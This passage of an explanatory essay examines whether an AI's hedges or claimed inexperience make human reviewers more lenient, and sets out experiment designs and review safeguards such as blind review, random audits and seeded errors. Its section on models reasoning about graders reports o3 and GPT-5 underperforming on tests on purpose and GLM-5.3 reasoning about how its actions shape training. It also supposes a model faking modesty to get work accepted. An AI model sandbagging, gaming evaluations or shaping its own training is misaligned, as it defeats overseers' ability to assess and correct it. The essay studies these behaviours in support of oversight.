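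Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reflect a model's confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question several more times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. For each model, they then averaged the confidence of statements that used the same hedge, so "I think" might mean 70% for a particular model.

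The averages carried over fairly well within one set of questions but less well to others. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently from least to most confident, but much of that consistency came from the gap between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged statements were excluded, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models apparently have some ability to judge when to hedge, but little ability to choose consistently between words like "perhaps" and "probably".

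Imitation could explain this, but so could training that never taught models the difference. Liu and Cohan had also told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results are weak evidence about unprompted hedging. Models may also be responding to social cues. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a finding by Jackson and others that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a user sounds anxious. People often do the same, for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

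A model could imitate beginners who write "I'm new to this", but chatbots rarely introduce themselves that way unless a company tells them to. If only one answer in 10,000 made the claim, the lenient lawyers in the earlier calculation would need about 84 rounds to raise that share to half. If the model never made the claim, their leniency could not make it more common.

### Models that reason about their graders

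To use modesty deliberately, a model would have to notice that someone will review its work, predict that modesty will help, and act on that prediction. There is good evidence that models do the first of these.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe how metagaming, which they define as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task as described, developed in o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. It increased during a part of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which o3 remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no such tasks.

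One of their tests produced something close to the evidence that would reveal deliberate modesty. In one version, the model learned before answering questions that a high score would block its release. In a second version, a low score would block it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. A researcher could look for strategic modesty in a similar way, by changing what the model believes about its reviewer and checking whether its self-descriptions change too.

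The released o3 also acted on the incentive more often. In the first version, it deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of cases, up from 1.7% late in the earlier training, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a different test, about falsifying a log, both kinds of behavior almost disappeared after further training. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight there or only stopped writing that reasoning down. In ordinary use, the reasoning appeared in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

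In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research also found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on tests on purpose, to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. This is sandbagging in the AI safety sense, and it differs from feigned inexperience, which would be meant to get the work accepted rather than to get a low score.

More recent evidence concerns models that consider effects beyond the current review. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, in tests by Apollo Research, occasionally considered that its answers might become training material. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in test scenarios that didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed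 from metagaming and reward-seeking earlier in training.

In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Similar reasoning could even lead a model to avoid false modesty so that it doesn't learn it. But the same ability would let a model with bad goals behave well during training so that training didn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman warn about this possibility but do not report seeing it.

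No published case shows a model feigning inexperience or any other weakness to get its work through review. There is evidence that some models can think about graders and training, but none that any of them has predicted that modesty would persuade a reviewer.

If a model did make such predictions, whether it sounded modest would depend, as in the selection argument, on whether modesty helped. A strategic model would sound confident if its grader was an AI judge that penalized hedges, but might sound humble if it expected a forgiving person. The clearest warning sign would therefore be a model that described its abilities differently to different audiences while its work stayed the same.

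### Rewarding honest admissions

Developers can also try to train models to describe their faults accurately. For example, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Eikema and others (2025) developed a form of additional training that brings a model's hedges closer to its actual uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving honesty its own reward. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then, when asked, report whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

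In the lawyer's office, this would mean grading the list of dates and the AI's account of its weaknesses separately. The AI would not lose reward for admitting that it had skipped the amendments, or gain any by pleading inexperience. That removes the incentive behind selection, provided that the grader can tell an honest account from a false one. The grader would also have to penalize the AI for claiming to be worse than it is, or false modesty would be a safe way to seem honest.

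Confessions work best for things the model knows it did, such as ignoring an instruction. An AI that misreads a contract without noticing can't confess the mistake, so an honest report can still leave the lawyer with wrong dates. It is also easy to undo the separation between the reward for confessing and the reward for the work. If a company showed the confessions to its reviewers and then trained the model on which ones they accepted, each admission would again affect the reward for the work, and the AI could again learn to admit whatever reviewers forgive.

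## How to design evaluations that control for self-descriptions

An experiment could show whether an AI's claimed inexperience changes how closely people check its work or only how leniently they grade it. The contract example provides most of the materials for it. Meanwhile, companies that have to review AI work can use other safeguards, several of them borrowed from airports and crime labs.

### One list with five introductions

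The experimenter starts with 50 contracts and a correct list of their renewal dates, then changes ten of the dates to plausible wrong ones. Each reviewer gets the list and the contracts, accepts or rejects every date, and grades the whole list from 1 to 10. The experimenter chooses at random which text comes with each reviewer's list.

| Group | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| No self-description | "Here are the renewal dates." |
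| General warning | The same line, then "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Hedge | The same line, with "probably" in front of ten dates |
| Claimed inexperience | The same line, then "I'm new to contracts and still learning." |
| Claimed expertise | The same line, then "I'm a specialist in contracts with long experience." |

The AI that calls itself a beginner doesn't say "please bear with me", because asking for patience would add warmth to the claim of inexperience. The hedges appear on two wrong dates and eight right ones, so they don't indicate where the errors are. This design tests how people react to hedging. Testing whether a real AI's hedges are useful would require the AI's own mistakes, because it couldn't have hedged errors that someone planted later.

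Each reviewer sees only one version, because someone who reviewed a beginner's list straight after an expert's would compare the two and might guess the purpose of the study. The experimenter should also prepare several lists with different errors and use each list equally often in all five groups, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of ten mistakes.

The errors need to vary in difficulty, because an experimenter who plants only easy ones might wrongly conclude that self-descriptions don't affect detection. Two experiments with AI reviewers suggest this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. A review that exposed the problem was always on the screen, and the models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, even when the text falsely claimed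 that someone had checked the broken requirement. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), AI reviewers were given computer code with notes from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points.

Someone also has to check the planted errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) altered 34 of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, then had to discard eight because experts disagreed about the right score or needed outside knowledge to see the mistake.

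### What to record

Software can log which contracts each reviewer opens, which pages they read and how long they spend on each date. If the work were a program, the software could also log which tests they ran. The reviewers' decisions show how many errors they found and how many correct dates they rejected.

After the final grade, reviewers should list every fault they noticed, including any they let pass, and estimate how many wrong dates are left. A fault a reviewer noticed and accepted is direct evidence of leniency. Asking these questions earlier could make everyone more suspicious. Dong and colleagues also measured suspicion separately from behavior. Their 12 experts rated how much they agreed with each AI score and could then revise their own score. A planted error got a lower agreement rating than a correct score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

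If reviewers earn money for every correct decision, they have little reason to be lenient, which was a problem with the quiz in the politeness experiment. So the grade should not affect their pay. A second task that calls for more judgment, such as grading a summary of the contracts' risks, would give reviewers more opportunity to be lenient.

### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Chen and colleagues' results show what an experimenter could miss by looking only at accuracy. Each recommendation came with either no explanation of how the AI had reached it, a short explanation, or a more detailed one. The explanations presented the AI's work as careful, so they were closer to claims of expertise than to modesty.

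| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80% | 70% |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Good recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.59 |

Accuracy fell by ten points, but the AI reviewers could tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well as before. They had become more willing to reject any recommendation, good or bad. Most of the change was in three open-weight models, while two Claude models barely changed. No people reviewed these recommendations, so human reviewers might react differently.

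For the contract experiment, a single equation can separate the two kinds of change:

z(chance of rejection) = a + b·W + g·G + h·W·G

W is 1 for a wrong date and 0 for a right one. G is 1 for reviewers who read the claim of inexperience and 0 for those who read no self-description. b is d′ without the claim, h is how much the claim changes d′, and g is how much it changes reviewers' willingness to reject a right date. The model should also allow for some reviewers being stricter and some contracts harder than others.

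Suppose the claim lowers the share of errors found from 70% to 60%, and reviewers without it reject 10% of right dates.

| Explanation | Right dates rejected with the claim | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 6% | −0.27 | 0 |
| Weaker checking | 10% | 0 | −0.27 |

The log of opened contracts would identify reviewers who skip some.

### How many reviewers it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs this many judgments of wrong dates in each group:

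n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

Ten judgments from one reviewer tell us less than ten from different reviewers, because a careful reviewer catches many errors and a careless one few. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With m judgments per person, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each reviewer checks ten wrong dates and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs 671 judgments, or about 68 reviewers instead of the 36 that would be enough if ρ were 0, which makes about 340 reviewers in all.

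Planting more errors reduces the number of reviewers needed by less than one might expect. With 20 errors each, the experiment still needs 52 reviewers per group, and no number of errors would bring that below 36. More errors would also make the list unrealistically bad.

The study may need more reviewers for two other reasons. First, comparing each of four self-descriptions with the plain list raises the chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by four corrects for this, but then the study needs about 96 reviewers per group. Second, 68 reviewers per group are enough to show that reviewers found fewer errors, but rather few to show why. If leniency is the cause, the share of correct dates that reviewers reject should fall from 10% to 6%. Detecting that drop takes about 88 reviewers per group, if each judges 40 correct dates and ρ is again 0.1.

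If each contract a reviewer opens takes 4 minutes, a reviewer who opens all 50 spends 200 minutes, so 480 reviewers would need up to 1,600 hours. That is expensive with lawyers but manageable with paralegals or law students.

### Safeguards for everyday review

A company reviewing real work can't randomize introductions every day, but it can change what reviewers see and when.

| Safeguard | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
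|---|---|---|
| Hiding self-descriptions until a first verdict | Forensic science, and indirectly AI reviewers | Reviewers lose hints about where to look |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | People using AI advice | The reviewer repeats the work |
| Fixed checklists | Medicine, with discouraging results on AI work | Reviewers may tick boxes without looking |
| Random audits | Sampling theory, with no direct test on AI work here | Most checks find nothing |
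| Seeded errors in live work | Airport screening and medical image labeling | Extra work and more false alarms |
| Statistical control for style | Public rankings of chatbots | It needs many comparisons |

### Hiding the self-description until a first verdict

The simplest safeguard is to remove the introduction, have the lawyer record a verdict, and only then show what the AI said about itself. In a similar forensic procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, examiners study the evidence from the crime before they see the suspect's sample or other information that might sway them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because it had wrongly linked a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

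There is good evidence that context can sway experts, which is the problem unmasking is meant to solve. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These findings don't show how much changing the order in which experts see information improves their accuracy. They also concern information about people, such as suspects, rather than a machine's remarks about itself.

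The closest test on AI work is Chen and colleagues' comparison, in which AI reviewers rejected the fewest good recommendations when they saw no account. The researchers suggest removing or shortening such accounts for reviewers that prove susceptible to them.

Telling reviewers to ignore the introduction may not work. Liu and Gao gave AI reviewers instructions that presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new examples. Having one model check each note in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained half as much, which wasn't statistically significant. These results cover only AI reviewers, but they favor changing the procedure over adding another instruction.

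An introduction is easy to remove, but removing hedges from the answers takes more care. "Probably 1 March" can become "1 March". In a summary of risks, however, "the supplier may be liable" might be an accurate statement of the law, and deleting "may" would introduce an error.

After the lawyer records a verdict, the software shows the original text and lets the lawyer change the verdict with a written reason. The company can also use these changes to track how much the introduction influences lawyers. If lawyers often switch from "reject" to "accept" after reading that the AI is a beginner, without opening anything new, they are probably being lenient.

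### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A stricter version also hides the AI's answer until the lawyer has read the contract and written down a date. This is a cognitive forcing function, a procedure that makes people stop and think when they make a decision.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 people in the study had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. With the forcing designs, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They chose the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and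 49% for people with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy, and people found them more complex.

The three procedures didn't differ significantly, so this isn't evidence that deciding first works better than a short delay. One of the two ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, much like a hedge, and did no better than the other.

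*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides stronger support for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom situations, and the AI advice was misleading in half of them.

| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
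| Plan and reason both right, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both right, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

If these estimates are right, deciding first gains 16 points when the advice is bad and loses one point when it is good, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is bad. But the loss could be about 12 points at the pessimistic end of Yan's margin of error, and deciding first would then help overall only if more than 40% of the advice was bad.

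Other results are less encouraging. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, people often switched to wrong advice even after answering first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so the AI's manner can't influence them. Using decisions from ten existing datasets, the researchers calculated that this scheme would be 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

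When the AI was wrong, though, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their first answer kept the right answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The scheme still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A company mainly worried about the rare wrong date might not want that tradeoff. Deciding first would also require the lawyer to read every contract, which is the work the AI was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a sample or for the most valuable contracts.

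### Fixed checklists

A checklist sets the standard for review before the lawyer first uses the AI. It might read, "Find the latest amendment, copy the renewal clause, and reject any date that differs by even one day." The last instruction makes it hard for the lawyer to be lenient with an AI that describes itself as a beginner.

Medicine provides some support. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions, which include checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. But the pilots described earlier who used an electronic checklist looked less at the aircraft itself, and two studies of AI work suggest a similar effect.

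In a preliminary test with 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, Liu and Gao's AI reviewer judged both functions correctly in ten pairs. When the tool's findings came as a checklist, the count fell to five or six, because the model declared more code safe after working through the list. The test was small, and the list came from the tool under review, unlike a standard that a company writes itself. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated anonymous chatbots with rating scales and checklists. They often merged criteria such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface impressions as the tasks became denser.

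Asking the lawyer to copy the clause should work better than a "date checked" box, because the copied text is evidence that the lawyer found the clause. This is a reasonable guess from these failures, but it still needs testing.

### Random audits

A lawyer who opens only the contracts with hedged dates will miss every wrong date that has no hedge. At the hedging rates measured earlier, 15 of the 86 unhedged dates were wrong.

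A random audit ignores the AI's flags. Suppose software picks 20 of the 86 unhedged dates at random, and a check has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. The audit takes 80 minutes and finds about 2.8 errors on average, with only a 4% chance of finding none. It won't correct the whole list, but it does show that unhedged dates can be wrong. If the company also audits some hedged dates, it can compare the two groups' error rates.

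The choice has to be random, because a reviewer who picks dates that look odd will learn little about errors in dates that look normal. The AI also mustn't be able to predict which dates the software will pick, or training could teach it to be careful only with those.

### Seeded errors and the rarity effect

Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert in everyday work. Airports in many countries do this with X-ray screeners. A system projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake threat. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

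One reason for the system is that people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and others, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and professional screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

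When targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This is partly because they need stronger evidence before they report a target. They also look at fewer objects in each image, so they check less thoroughly. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, whatever the AI says about itself.

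Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote strengthens whichever answer most people lean toward. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students seems to have missed even more.

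The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. In the real work, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The researchers mixed in cells with known answers and gave participants feedback on those. Raising the cancerous share of these known cells from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the real work but increased false alarms. Seeded errors would have a similar effect on the lawyer's list.

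When 20% of the cells with known answers were cancerous, combined yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Asking people for probabilities instead, and using the known answers to correct each person's bias and then the group's, cut the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

However, seeding can take more time than it saves. If only five of the lawyer's 100 dates are wrong, the company needs to add 19 old contracts with wrong dates to bring the error rate to 20%. Opening all 119 contracts takes 476 minutes and finds about four real errors. At 50 minutes of phone calls per error, that saves only 200 minutes. In this case, seeding is worth it only if a missed renewal is far worse for the company than for the lawyer. Someone must also remove every seeded date before the list reaches the calendar.

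Inserting test cases may also not be the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting them did not improve sensitivity compared with screening each image twice.

Seeded errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security screeners to rate 600 X-ray images of bags with fake threats inserted. The images came from the screeners' own airport, where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. The sample included a disproportionate number of images that screeners had missed. After adjusting for this, about 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot these flaws instead of the threats.

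Errors that a person invents may be easier to catch than an AI's own, so a lawyer who finds 90% of the invented errors could find far fewer of the AI's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the errors left in AI research after human review will resemble those that people don't spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers, acknowledges this limitation of planted errors. It also didn't count false alarms, which are needed to calculate d′. A company can make its test more realistic by seeding new lists with mistakes that its AI made and its reviewers previously missed.

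### Statistical control for style

Public rankings of chatbots face a related problem, because voters may reward long or neatly formatted answers. Chatbot Arena offers a ranking that adjusts for differences in length and formatting. The same method could adjust for self-descriptions:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (hedges in A − hedges in B)

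The analyst uses many votes to estimate the models' strengths together with γ, the effect of one extra hedge on the log-odds of winning. If γ is −0.3 and two models are equally strong, an answer with one extra hedge wins about 43% of the time instead of 50%. The analyst then ranks the models by strength alone.

This adjustment works only if each model sometimes hedges and sometimes doesn't. If only one model introduces itself as a beginner, and it does so in every answer, no number of votes can separate the effect of the introduction from the model's ability. If models hedge mostly when they are wrong, voters will mark hedged answers down for good reason, and the adjustment will partly excuse the errors. Adding and removing hedges at random while keeping the content fixed avoids both problems, as in the earlier test where hedges made a stronger model lose to a weaker one.

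### Does hiding caveats waste useful information?

The main objection to blind review is that an AI's caveats may be true and helpful. In the earlier example with 40 checks, well-placed hedges helped the lawyer find 10.5 errors instead of 6.4, so hiding the hedges would leave about four more errors undetected.

Forensic scientists have had the same argument. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the persistent view that context makes examiners more accurate, and a reply by Bill Thompson, who uses a mathematical model to show that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers an examiner's threshold. His reply is persuasive for information such as photographs of a victim's injuries, which have no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. It is weaker for a statement such as "the clause is ambiguous", which is about the question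 the lawyer has to answer.

When information is relevant, forensic scientists control when examiners see it instead of withholding it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded form of unmasking in which examiners start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least biasing. For AI work, this means graders score the answers before they see the AI's caveats. The company can do this on a random sample of contracts. If the caveats in the sample are accurate, lawyers can use caveats to choose which of the remaining contracts to check.

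The sample also lets the company grade the caveats themselves. One way is the Brier score, which Yan used to grade people's confidence and which could grade an AI's in the same way. Let q be the chance of error that the AI's words imply for a date, and let y be 1 if the date is wrong and 0 if it is right. The score is the average of (q − y)², and lower is better. If the true chance of error is p, the expected score is

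(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence doesn't improve the score. In the table, 20 of 100 dates are wrong, and the chance of error is 75% for hedged dates and about 6% for unhedged ones.

| What the AI says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Hedges 15 wrong dates and five right ones | 0.08 |
| "About 20% of these dates are wrong" | 0.16 |
| Nothing, taken to mean no errors | 0.20 |
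| Hedges 20 dates at random | 0.24 |
| "I'm a beginner, so expect 60% of these to be wrong" | 0.32 |

The company could give credit only for scores below 0.16, the score anyone could get by knowing just the overall error rate. The well-placed hedges would then earn credit, the accurate general warning would earn none, and random hedges and exaggerated inexperience would lose credit. "I'm still learning" should earn none because it doesn't imply a particular error rate. For hedges, the company has to decide in advance what probability each phrase means or ask the AI for a percentage. Asking for a percentage is probably safer, given how loosely models use words like "perhaps".

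No experiment described here has used this two-part grading on AI work. The grading requires errors the AI made itself, found through a random audit, because the AI had no chance to hedge seeded errors. The two grades have to stay separate, as with the confessions described earlier. An AI could earn a perfect score for its caveats by getting a date wrong on purpose and saying so, but the lawyer's blind grade would still count the date as wrong.
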